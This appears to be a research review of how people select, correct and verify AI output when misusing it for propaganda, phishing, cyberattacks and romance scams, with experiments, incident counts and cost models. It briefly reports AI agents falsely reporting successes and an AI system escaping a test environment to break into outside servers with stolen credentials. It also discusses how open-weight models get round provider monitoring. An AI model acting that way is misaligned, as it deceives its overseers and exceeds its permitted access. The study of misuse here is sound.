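# Human operators in the misuse of AI: selecting, correcting and verifying outputs

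## What people do with AI output before they misuse it

A person misuses an AI system when they deliberately use it to cause harm, for instance to defraud someone or break into a company's network. Most of the systems involved are the same general-purpose chat assistants and coding tools that hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary work. They produce text, images and code on request. Some also work as agents, carrying out a series of actions with software tools and then reporting what they have done. All of this, including the agent's report, is output. The operator is the person who directs the system towards the harmful end.

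Operators seldom use AI output unchanged, because it can contain errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes systems that make up facts, write buggy code and give wrong answers with confidence. Fraudsters and hackers get the same flawed output as everyone else, and someone has to deal with the flaws. How much work that takes, and how much of it still needs a person, directly affects how much harm an operator can do.

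### From a goal to a finished result

The operator sets a goal, asks the AI system for something, selects, corrects and verifies what comes back, and then uses the result. A harmless example shows these steps just as well as a criminal one. Suppose the secretary of a gardening club writes the monthly newsletter with an AI system. She wants more members to come to the spring work day, so she asks the system for four versions of an opening paragraph.

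Two of the versions are stiff and one is far too long, so she keeps the fourth and discards the others. This is selection, which means choosing among outputs without changing them.

But it calls the club by its old name, and the table of dates runs off the page. She types in the new name herself and tells the system to redo the table. Both steps are correction, which means changing a faulty output or having the AI system change it.

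The newsletter also says the hall opens at nine o'clock. The sentence is well written, but rereading it can't show whether it is true, so she telephones the caretaker, who tells her ten. Her call is an example of verification, which means finding out whether an output works or is true before relying on it. When she changes nine to ten, she is correcting again.

Verification matters more once an agent is involved. Suppose an operator has an agent email a newsletter to all 140 members, and it reports that every message went out. She can check the sent-mail folder or take the report on trust. Agents sometimes report a success that never happened or a finding that is not real. Such a fabricated result, often called a hallucination, looks just like a true one until somebody checks it against something outside the report.

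Selection determines which outputs the operator keeps, correction changes what an output contains, and verification changes only what the operator knows. People easily confuse them because all three can happen within a few minutes, often in a loop where a failed check leads to a repair and the repaired version needs its own check. But they require different things. The secretary needed a sense of her readers to choose a paragraph, and she needed to phone a caretaker to check the opening time. The same distinctions apply to misuse. A fraudster who picks the most convincing of several messages is selecting, a hacker who has the AI system repair a program that crashes is correcting, and a hacker who finds out whether a password in an agent's report is real is verifying.

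### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody observes operators systematically, so researchers learn about them from providers' records, session logs that investigators recover from attackers, traces in published text or code, and controlled experiments.

Providers, the companies that run AI models as a service, can see users' requests, the model's outputs, and follow-up messages such as a complaint that the code does not run. Their records are therefore good evidence of correction. They are weaker evidence of selection, since an operator can copy one draft out of five without telling the system which, and weaker still for verification done on another machine. Providers can also study many users at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed people who misused its service and found that the most dangerous differed from the rest in the techniques they asked for, but not in the product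 they used to reach the model. It expects requests to become a poorer guide to who is most dangerous as techniques spread among these users.

An analysis of this kind covers only the accounts that one company caught among its own customers. It misses competent operators who never attracted attention and everyone who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider. Bengio and colleagues note that such use can take place entirely offline and outside any oversight. Other researchers still rely heavily on these records. Verizon's 2025 annual study of data breaches, as quoted by TechInformed, credits its evidence of attackers' AI use to reports by "the AI platforms themselves".

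Session logs are running records of instructions and results that some AI tools keep on the operator's side. Investigators occasionally find logs that an attacker has left exposed, as the security group Talos did with those discussed in the section on fixing generated code. A log can show the whole exchange in order, including failed attempts, whether or not a provider was monitoring it. But the operators who leave logs exposed are careless, and they may well also need the most repairs and check the least, so operators probably look clumsier in these logs than they are on average.

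Sometimes only the finished product is available, and investigators infer from its style that an AI system made it. The OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that Google's threat researchers stopped a criminal group that planned to attack many targets through a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. The signs of AI authorship included explanatory notes in the code of the kind a tutor would write. Such signs can reveal that an AI system took part, but they reveal little about how many drafts the operator rejected or how many repairs the code went through. Heavy editing also removes these signs, so the cases identified this way over-represent people who used output nearly raw. The inference is even less reliable for prose. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which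 people, after a five-minute conversation, mistook text from the model GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time.

Experiments avoid the guesswork because the researchers set the task and record every step, but they are less realistic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents tackled security puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, inside a sealed-off computer environment. The puzzles stood in for separate technical parts of a real operation. The agents solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning. They were also poor at correction. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, and when an attempt produced an error, they typically failed to find the fault or change their approach.

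A result like that could overstate or understate how much AI would help in a real attack. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model may have seen the test problems in training, which inflates its score. But a test of an agent working alone also counts mistakes that a person could quickly correct as failures, so it understates what the two could do together. The choice of problems also matters a great deal. One system they mention finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one. For biological and chemical weapons, researchers cannot lawfully or safely run the real task, so they often use harmless laboratory procedures to measure uplift (how much better a person does with AI than with the other resources available).

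### The public record of attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, brings together much of this material for cyberattacks. It lists operations since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. Each entry covers one operation that a provider, a security firm, a government or the press has written up. The ledger defines attacks broadly, including frauds with faked video calls as well as break-ins to computer networks, and its earliest entry is a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) says he built the ledger over a few weeks to find out how much attackers really use AI. He says it has missed some cases and got others wrong.

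On 17 November 2026 the ledger listed 289 attacks. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and ran on its own in 25, and these proportions have shifted quickly.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI assisted a human | AI semi-autonomous or on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 |

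The last column rose from none of the year's reports in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. Miessler describes this as AI "running the attack", which slightly overstates it, since most of the cases in that column are semi-autonomous. Reports of AI assisting a human also rose, from 67 to 98, and are still the majority in 2026.

The ledger grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI. The 146 "confirmed" entries have a statement from the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as a provider's records, recovered prompts or malicious software that contacts an AI model as it runs. For the 110 "strong" entries, a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from what the attackers left behind, such as code that looks machine-written. The other 33 are "suspected", meaning that AI use is plausible but the evidence is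 thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own boast. The OECD entry treats telltale marks in code as confirmation that an AI system wrote it. Under the ledger's definitions, such marks alone would make an entry "strong", not "confirmed".

A grade applies only to the claim that the attackers used AI at all, not to the label describing how much of the attack the AI ran. The label is also vague about the operator's share of the work. An attack in which the AI "ran on its own" may still have had a person who picked the target beforehand and sorted through the stolen files afterwards. Independent checks are also scarce. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 attacks, one publisher reported 201, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

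These figures are counts and can't be read as rates, because nobody knows how many attacks took place or how many of those involved AI. The ledger includes only what somebody noticed and chose to publish, and both detection and publication change over time. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 fall in February and concern hacking groups that used ChatGPT, so one provider's decision to publish can noticeably change a year's total. Bengio and colleagues report that people and institutions often hesitate to disclose AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment, and that an apparent rise in attacks may partly reflect better detection. MIT, which runs a separate tracker of AI incidents, says that voluntary reporting biases its sample and that readers should treat trends in the data as indicative.

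The share of autonomous cases has a further weakness. Publishers probably pick out attacks that an AI system largely ran more readily than AI-written scam emails, because such attacks are more newsworthy. This gives some reason to doubt that AI largely ran 45% of AI-assisted attacks in 2026, but much less reason to doubt that the share has risen. An attack run by AI would have been bigger news in 2024 than it is now, and the ledger has none from that year, so the zero for 2024 is probably more informative than the 45% for 2026.

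### Where agents needed people at the end of 2025

The ledger records how much the AI did, but the best general account of what the humans did is the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 and based on evidence from before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that agents at that time could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. In research settings, the agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's progress, and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in.

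In AI-assisted cyberattacks, people supplied the strategy, divided the operation into smaller tasks, and intervened when the system made an error or produced something unsafe. The AI handled technical tasks such as writing code or identifying targets. Even in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the most automated case then on record, people still made the critical decisions. No AI system was then known to have carried out a real attack from beginning to end.

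Compared with the newsletter, this account has the human set the goal, do much of the asking and make many of the corrections. The puzzle experiment published the same month supports the point about correction, since its agents also broke down when something had gone wrong and needed repair. It is odd that the list of human tasks omits verification, because the same review puts made-up information among the main failures of current systems. The review may count checking as part of intervening.

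All of this describes agents that, by the review's own estimate, could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and it has dated fast. The ledger now lists 25 attacks in which the AI ran on its own, and some of the clearest cases of autonomous hacking had no malicious operator. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that one of its systems had escaped from a testing ground. It had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information it needed for a task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. These incidents were accidents rather than misuse, since nobody had directed the systems towards a harmful end. But they took place on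 real networks, and they show that a break-in no longer always needs a person to get the agent past its mistakes.

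## Choosing and editing generated text

A propaganda article or a fraudulent email only has to persuade its reader. It doesn't have to be true, or to run as a program does. Text is therefore well suited to studying selection and light correction, because researchers can ask people what they believe after reading or count how many click on a link. A few experiments have compared text that a person chose or edited with model output that no one had selected or edited.

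### Human-machine teams in 2021

The idea of a person and a model writing propaganda together predates today's chat assistants. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, got early access to GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI unveiled in 2020. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) assessed how well GPT-3 did six jobs common in disinformation campaigns. The model needed little human help to write many short variations on a theme. For messages aimed at particular groups, and for messages meant to change people's minds, the researchers worked with it as what they called a human-machine team. They concluded that GPT-3 did best alongside "an adept operator and editor".

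In a survey about sanctions on China, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions doubled after they saw five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. This figure covers only selected messages, so we can't tell from it how much the selection contributed.

CSET imagined future campaigns in which a few senior managers instruct a machine, review what it writes and pick the most promising results, instead of supervising a staff of writers. Ben Buchanan, one of the co-authors, described a slightly different approach in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), saying the model lets operators try many variants of a message and "see what sticks". Managers who review drafts use their own judgement to select text before publication, while operators who publish many variants rely on the audience's response afterwards.

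### What discarding weak articles added

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured separately what the sanctions survey had combined. They took six articles of at most 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3 write three new articles on each of the six topics, 18 in all, and discarded drafts only if they were too short or too long.

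The study surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Respondents first said how far they agreed with the main claims of four of the articles before reading anything about them, which provided the control figure. They then read one article on each of the two remaining topics, either original propaganda or text generated by GPT-3, and said how far they agreed with the main claims on those topics.

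| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic (control) | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, after a person discarded two | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited input | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited input, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

Unreviewed GPT-3 text therefore did most of the work by itself. It raised agreement by 19 percentage points, against 23 for the originals.

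For the selection in the fourth row, a person read each article and checked only whether its title or body made the intended claim. Two of the 18 did not, so the usable share (the fraction of outputs that an operator accepts after review) was 89%. Without those two, the average rose by two points, and the remaining gap to the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. Goldstein and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-3 had become as persuasive as the originals. That slightly overstates the result, since a gap could remain that was too small to detect.

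The two rejected articles were probably very weak. If every article counts equally, agreement among their readers must have averaged about 27%, hardly more than among people who had read nothing. A quick reading caught these failures, but they were rare enough that an operator who skipped it would have lost only those two percentage points of agreement.

Editing the input helped by about three points. The original propaganda contained typing errors and awkward grammar, so the researchers cleaned up the material given to GPT-3 to see what a fluent English speaker could add. They improved the request but did not edit the text that GPT-3 produced, and none of the conditions tested rewriting finished articles.

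The last row is weaker evidence for human selection than its five-point lead over the originals suggests, because the "best" articles were those that had scored highest in the survey itself. Somebody choosing before publication would not have that information. Picking the highest of three survey results also overstates how persuasive the winner is, because chance pushes some scores up and others down even among equally good articles. Some of the differences were real, as three of the 18 unedited articles did significantly worse than the propaganda they imitated. Still, an ordinary reading achieved only 45.6%, and 52.7% is closer to a ceiling on what selection could have achieved with this model.

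### Newer models leave less to discard

GPT-3 is now an old model, and some later papers report experiments done well before publication. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages changed attitudes to public policies about as much as messages by ordinary members of the public. According to a Stanford Department of Sociology summary with the same title, the experiments took place in late 2022 and used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and in some conditions people had picked the messages from a larger set. The findings support those of Goldstein and colleagues, but they concern models of the same generation.

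Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, tested how often newer models produce propaganda when asked. They had three models write articles for about 1,000 claims and used a classifier, a program trained to recognise propaganda, to check the results. It labelled as propaganda 99% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 99% of those by Mistral Small 3 and 77% of those by Meta's Llama 3.1. Human annotators reviewed two batches of 100 Llama articles and agreed with the classifier on 90 articles in one batch and 93 in the other.

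Someone weeding out failures would have removed almost nothing from the output of two of the three models, but nearly a quarter of the third's. These rates are not directly comparable with the 89% for GPT-3, because the classifier checked for the rhetoric of propaganda, such as appeals to fear, and a text can be full of that without convincing anyone.

Newer models also persuade well. In recent survey experiments, messages from models released in 2025 outperformed real campaign advertisements. But the newer studies don't repeat the comparison between selected and unselected text. When a model produces fewer failures, reviewers gain less by discarding them, though these studies don't show whether picking the best of several good drafts still helps.

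### Phishing emails with and without a reviewer

Phishing emails try to trick recipients into clicking a link or giving something away, and spear phishing tailors the email to one person. Researchers can measure a phishing email's success by behaviour instead of opinion, and an early result favoured human involvement. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), regarded in the field as one of the first such experiments, compared emails written by GPT-4, emails people wrote using an established method, and emails that combined the two approaches.

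In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a study with 112 participants, up to 44% clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with up to 79% for the human-crafted ones. An operator who sent GPT-4's text unedited in 2023 was therefore missing out on many clicks.

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, adding a group in which a person reviewed the AI's work. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and explained the deception afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 25. The control group received an ordinary scam email, and the second group received an email written by human experts. The third group received emails that software researched, wrote and sent by itself, using Anthropic's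 Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing. The fourth group's emails came from the same software, but a person could correct the background research or the text before they went out.

In the control group 12% clicked. The experts' email and the fully automated emails both reached 54%, and the reviewed emails reached 56%.

The reviewers corrected the research for 8% of the emails and the text of 48%. Three quarters of the text changes were small, such as replacing a word or two. Review averaged 2 minutes 41 seconds per message, compared with about 34 minutes to research and write one entirely by hand. Heiding and colleagues concluded that human intervention was "already becoming redundant" because it added little quality for its cost.

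The click rates can't support that conclusion. In a group of 25, a difference of two percentage points amounts to half a person. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 26 points in favour of the unreviewed emails to about 30 points in favour of the reviewed ones, so the results are compatible with review being very useful, useless or even harmful. To detect a true difference of two points reliably, the researchers would have needed nearly 10,000 people in each group. They chose their sample size to detect large effects, and it was big enough to show that the AI-written emails drew more clicks than the ordinary scam email.

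Their record of what needed changing is better evidence. They judged that 71% of the AI-written emails needed no changes, 25% needed minor changes of wording and 4% needed some reordering. None needed work to make it credible or relevant to the recipient, whereas three quarters of the AI-written emails from 2023 that they used for comparison did. The researchers were grading their own tool's output, which is a weakness, but generous grading is unlikely to explain most of a change that large.

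The reviewers changed the text of nearly half the emails they could edit, yet they judged that only 29% of the AI-written emails overall needed a change. They must have found far fewer faults in the emails they assessed only afterwards. People who can edit may well change more than the text requires, and Heiding and colleagues suspect that many of the small changes were unnecessary.

The researchers had also exercised judgement before any email was sent, by comparing several models and putting considerable effort into refining their instructions. "Fully automated" therefore means only that nobody looked at the individual messages. Because every participant had to receive an email, the reviewers could correct a bad one but not discard it, so the experiment tested correction but not selection.

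### A larger trial with no reviewed group

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published a journal version of the experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. It reports the same 101 participants and the same click rates, so it does not count as a replication. The study closest to a replication is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), who sent test emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training.

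Automated personalized emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, while personalized emails that the researchers wrote by hand drew clicks from 24.2% (24 of 99 delivered emails). Generic emails drew clicks from about 4%, whether AI or people wrote them. The gap between 10.0% and 24.2% is statistically significant even with so few handwritten emails, and it contradicts the finding by Heiding and colleagues that software and experts performed equally well.

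Several differences could explain this. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models on their own hardware rather than a leading commercial one. They also held the software to a harder standard, because they wrote 100 separate emails themselves, which took nearly 12 hours, whereas Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote a single email for their whole group. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, adds that the recipients had already received security training and knew a test was coming. That probably lowered all the click rates, but it can't easily account for the gap, because the people who received the human-written emails had the same warning.

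The trial had no group in which a person reviewed the AI's emails. The 14-point gap roughly shows how much a human could have added with these models, but not how much of the gap a couple of minutes' editing would have closed. Czybik and colleagues thought the main weakness was the information the software had gathered about people, which a reviewer who only polishes sentences would not fix. Selection alone did not achieve much either. The researchers picked the most convincing draft for the generic AI email, and it still did no better than the human-written generic email.

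The two experiments are compatible if the value of review depends on the model. On this reading, a reviewer could add little to the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 but a good deal to that of smaller models. Much stronger models are now available, so the Sonnet result is probably more relevant, but a trial with a reviewed group of several hundred people would be a far better guide than either experiment.

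### Published without a reader

Outside experiments, operators decide for themselves whether to review generated text, and some evidently do not. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, a website posing as an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation. It had copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. Outsiders can date the change because some articles still contained notes from the model.

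Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after this switch. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

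The site more than doubled its output with no measurable loss of quality, even though it checked the text so loosely that it published the model's notes. Wack and colleagues caution that other things about the operation may have changed at the same time. Outsiders don't know how many people worked there or what they read before publication.

The leftover notes also showed that an AI system had scored possible source stories for importance. Wack and colleagues could not tell whether the scores alone determined which stories ran or whether a person made the choice using the scores as a guide. In either case, the operators had handed part of the selection to software.

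The operators probably didn't need to be careful with most of the articles. Wack and colleagues think that most of the site's content was there to make it look like a real newspaper. The site's main purpose was to spread more than a dozen invented stories, which the researchers describe as carefully crafted. One of these, a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, and members of the US Congress repeated it. A stray note in a routine crime report would have done little to stop these stories from spreading.

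The same lapse turned up on a much larger scale in France. CopyCop is a network of imitation news sites that spreads invented or slanted stories for a pro-Russian operation known as Storm-1516. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, gathered 2,646 of its French articles, published on 84 sites between December 2024 and December 2025, and found leftover model text on 50 of the sites. In 115 articles this text included comments on the model's instructions or source material, in 81 it presented the model as an expert of some kind, and in 42 there was stray English in the French. The researchers gave each article only one label, so the total is 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. One article included the model's point-by-point account of how it had followed ten editorial instructions.

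These counts are approximate because they rely on detection by an AI model, which the researchers did not test against human-labelled articles. Most of the 81 "expert" cases came from a single site, and the collection includes only pages that were still online when the researchers tried to retrieve them.

Even so, anyone who read an article containing such a note would have noticed it, so either nobody read those articles before publication or nobody minded. The share that went unread could be far higher than 9%, because an unread article without a leftover note looks just like a reviewed one. Repetition is another sign of mass production. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a set of ordinary French press articles.

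The persuasion experiments suggest that these operations lost few readers by skipping review. Skipping it did more damage to their secrecy, because the notes gave investigators the date of DC Weekly's switch and a copy of CopyCop's editorial instructions.

### What creators and defenders said

Published text can't show what operators wanted from AI. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) asked people directly, interviewing 72 participants around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In India they interviewed both creators, such as influencers and political consultants, and defenders, such as fact-checkers and journalists. In Taiwan they interviewed only defenders, so their findings about operators there are limited to what outsiders could observe. Much of what the Indian creators described was not misuse. For example, some candidates had authorised AI versions of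 their own voices to deliver speeches in several languages.

Creators valued AI more for variety than for finding one excellent text. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT gave him or her a wider range of words and ideas for captions than a hired writer would. Older campaigns had many accounts repeat a single handwritten message, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* links that practice to people's tendency to believe what they have heard before. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake messages for a real consensus when AI had varied the wording than when the messages were identical. An operator who wants hundreds of different posts has little reason to search for the best one, and GPT-3 could already produce such variety in 2021 with hardly any human help.

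AI has also taken over some language work. Defenders in Taiwan used to recognise posts from mainland China by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, and they said that AI helps operators avoid these mistakes. In the GPT-3 experiment, a fluent English speaker had to clean up awkward language in the input. A current model can do much of that itself, at least in widely used languages. Daepp and colleagues found AI weaker in many languages spoken in India.

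People still did other parts of the work. Indian operators continued to pay people to post content because that labour was cheap. Creators also made decisions that depended on knowing their audience and their own position. One political consultant said he made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon so that viewers would know it was artificial. He thought it delivered the message just as well, and it carried less risk.

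Indian influencers and marketers repeatedly raised the risk of being arrested or losing clients if they published something deceptive under a name people knew, so they have a strong reason to check AI output closely. Troll groups and content farms (businesses that build online audiences to sell access to them) use accounts they can rename or delete, so a bad post does them much less harm. Similarly, after the BBC exposed DC Weekly, its operators were soon running several new sites that looked much the same.

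## What reviewing output costs

An AI model can write a social media post for a fraction of a cent. But if a person reads every draft before anything is posted, the operator also pays for that person's time, including time spent on discarded drafts. The price of generating text is therefore a poor guide to what such an operation spends.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose generating a draft takes g hours of labour, reviewing it takes r hours, and a share p of drafts is usable. The operator needs 1/p drafts on average to get a usable one, so each usable draft takes (g + r)/p hours. If writing the same thing by hand takes w hours, AI saves labour only when (g + r)/p is less than w, which means p must exceed (g + r)/w.

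In a hypothetical case, writing a message by hand takes 10 minutes, reviewing a draft takes 2, and generating one takes almost no time. Using the model saves time only if more than 2/10, or 20%, of the drafts are usable. If half are usable, the reviewer reads an average of two drafts for each one accepted, which takes 4 minutes. If only a tenth are usable, each accepted message takes 20 minutes, twice as long as writing it by hand. Even if every draft were usable, each message would still take 2 minutes to review, however fast generation became.

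*From Hype to ROI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to legitimate work, estimating what AI saves the staff who handle an organisation's security alerts. Its model assumes that a person who gets a wrong answer redoes the whole task by hand instead of asking for another draft. With the invented numbers and a usable share of half, the task would take an average of 7 minutes instead of 4, but the break-even point would still be 20%.

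### Musser's estimates for propaganda

When chat assistants became popular, some researchers doubted that they would save propagandists money, because human writers were already cheap. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated the possible savings for short social media posts. Little is known about how propaganda operations spend money, so Musser used a wide range of values for each quantity.

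| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job advertisements and press reports on Russian operations |
| Posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 | Reported quotas at the same operations |
| Speed of prompting and reviewing, compared with writing | 2 to 10 times as fast | Studies of programmers using AI code suggestions |
| Cost of generating one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Prices at OpenAI and Cohere in June 2023, with an allowance for running an open-weight model |

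Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and calculated the costs for each. On average, a human-written post cost 44 cents, and AI began to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 12% to 51%, mainly because nobody knew how much faster reviewing would be than writing.

If 75% of the posts were usable, the operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts (95% interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). Musser's averages imply that each accepted post would cost about 13 cents, including nearly 12 cents for the reviewer's time. Without review, each post would cost about 1 cent.

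Three million dollars is not much for a state. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked documents suggesting that Russia's digital influence operations have an annual budget of hundreds of millions. Musser's estimate also covers only writing, and Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. Money may not even be the deciding factor, since Musser points out that a government department whose standing depends on its headcount has little reason to replace its writers.

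The review speed is the weakest assumption, since accepting a line of suggested code is not much like judging a propaganda post. Speed also depends on the share of drafts considered usable. Musser counts a draft as usable if it needs only a light edit, so reviewers who edit more will accept more drafts but take longer over each. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, review was nearly 13 times as fast as producing an email by hand, partly because the software had also done the research. Musser's range may therefore be too low for some tasks.

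### What monitoring adds to the cost

A provider that notices misuse can close the operator's account. Musser assumed that each closure would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, at an average cost of $6.84. The provider also sees the drafts an operator discards, so an operator who can use only a small share of the outputs runs a higher risk of detection for each post published.

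If 75% of drafts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, the provider would need about a 4% chance of detecting misuse with each output (95% interval 0.9% to 12%) to remove the financial incentive to use AI. At that rate, an account would last 25 drafts on average. Below about 0.1% per output, monitoring adds almost nothing to the operator's costs.

Monitoring adds much less to an operator's costs if they can switch to an open-weight model, because it can never add more than switching would. Musser estimates that if the open-weight model performs 90% as well as the monitored one, and both produce usable text more than half the time, monitoring adds less than $250,000 over 10 million posts. The paper also puts the added cost at $740,000 when 75% of the monitored model's outputs and 70% of the open-weight model's are usable, but this doesn't follow from its formula. At Musser's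 average costs, the posts would cost about $1.34 million with the monitored model and $1.44 million with the open-weight one, so monitoring could add only about $100,000. This lower figure strengthens Musser's conclusion that monitoring has little effect on costs when a good open-weight alternative exists.

Monitoring can still be useful. In a summary for CSET, Musser suggests that a detection rate of roughly 1% per output may be enough to push propagandists towards open-weight models. The calculation also assumes that a closed account sets an operator back by a few hours, and it leaves out the chance that a provider's records expose the whole operation.

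### Which assumptions have dated

Generation has become far cheaper since June 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in the price of model text between 2020 and 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. But even free generation would lower Musser's average break-even share only from about 25% to about 20%, because nearly all of the cost was already labour.

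The usable share has changed more. In 2021 a draft usually failed because it was poorly written or missed the point. Current models write well, but some often refuse. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. In July 2026, the share of responses that repeated a claim at full strength or made it more harmful ranged from 9% to 91% across models. Three models were below Musser's 25% break-even point, one was almost at it, and the other 13 were well above.

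This comparison is rough. Another AI model graded the responses, and a post can repeat a claim without being good enough to publish. A reviewer can also recognise a refusal in a moment, so a model that often refuses wastes less of their time than one that writes plausible but poor drafts.

The results weaken the case for monitoring to raise costs. Musser expected propagandists to prefer the monitored commercial models because they were slightly better than the open-weight ones. But in the test by Quelle and colleagues, several open-weight models complied more often than any model from OpenAI or Anthropic. If an open-weight model gives a propagandist a larger share of usable output, monitoring the commercial models does not raise the cost of writing.

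### Bad outputs that pass review

The break-even formula assumes perfect review. It has no term for bad outputs that the reviewer accepts by mistake, or for the resulting harm to the operator.

Suppose the reviewer in the invented example accepts every good draft and a tenth of the bad ones. If half the drafts are good, one in 11 accepted messages is bad. If only a fifth are good, two in seven are bad. A lower share of usable drafts thus raises both the cost of each accepted message and the proportion of accepted messages that are bad.

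Generating more drafts doesn't improve these proportions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point about automatic checks such as software tests, which also let some wrong answers through. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. If the same is true of human readers, stronger models will give reviewers fewer bad drafts, but each one will be harder to spot.

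If the reviewer misses a share m of the bad drafts and each miss takes the operator time h to put right, a good accepted output takes an average of (g + r + m(1 − p)h)/p. Suppose that half the drafts are usable, the reviewer misses a tenth of the bad ones, and each miss takes an hour to put right. Each draft then takes 2 minutes of review plus an average of 3 minutes of repair, so a good message takes 10 minutes, the same as writing one by hand.

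The size of h varies widely between operations. It was small for the imitation news sites that published a model's stray notes, at least where their readers were concerned. A fraudster who has spent weeks winning one person's trust can lose much more from a single bad message.

### Romance scams and forced labour

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers do most of the chatting. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and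 AI specialists.

The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff and found that 87% made first contact with victims and built trust, while the other 13% handled management, the final theft, money laundering and technical systems. In the abstract, they apply the 87% to scam labour in general and call this work "readily susceptible to automation". But the figure comes from a single division, and it measures how many staff chatted with victims, not how much of their work an AI system could take over.

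The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on said that workers used ChatGPT every day to polish their wording, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. Workers copied the results across by hand, so a person still handled each message. Some compounds were testing automated greetings, or software that let one worker keep up several conversations at once, but no insider described a compound that had fully automated trust-building or an entire scam.

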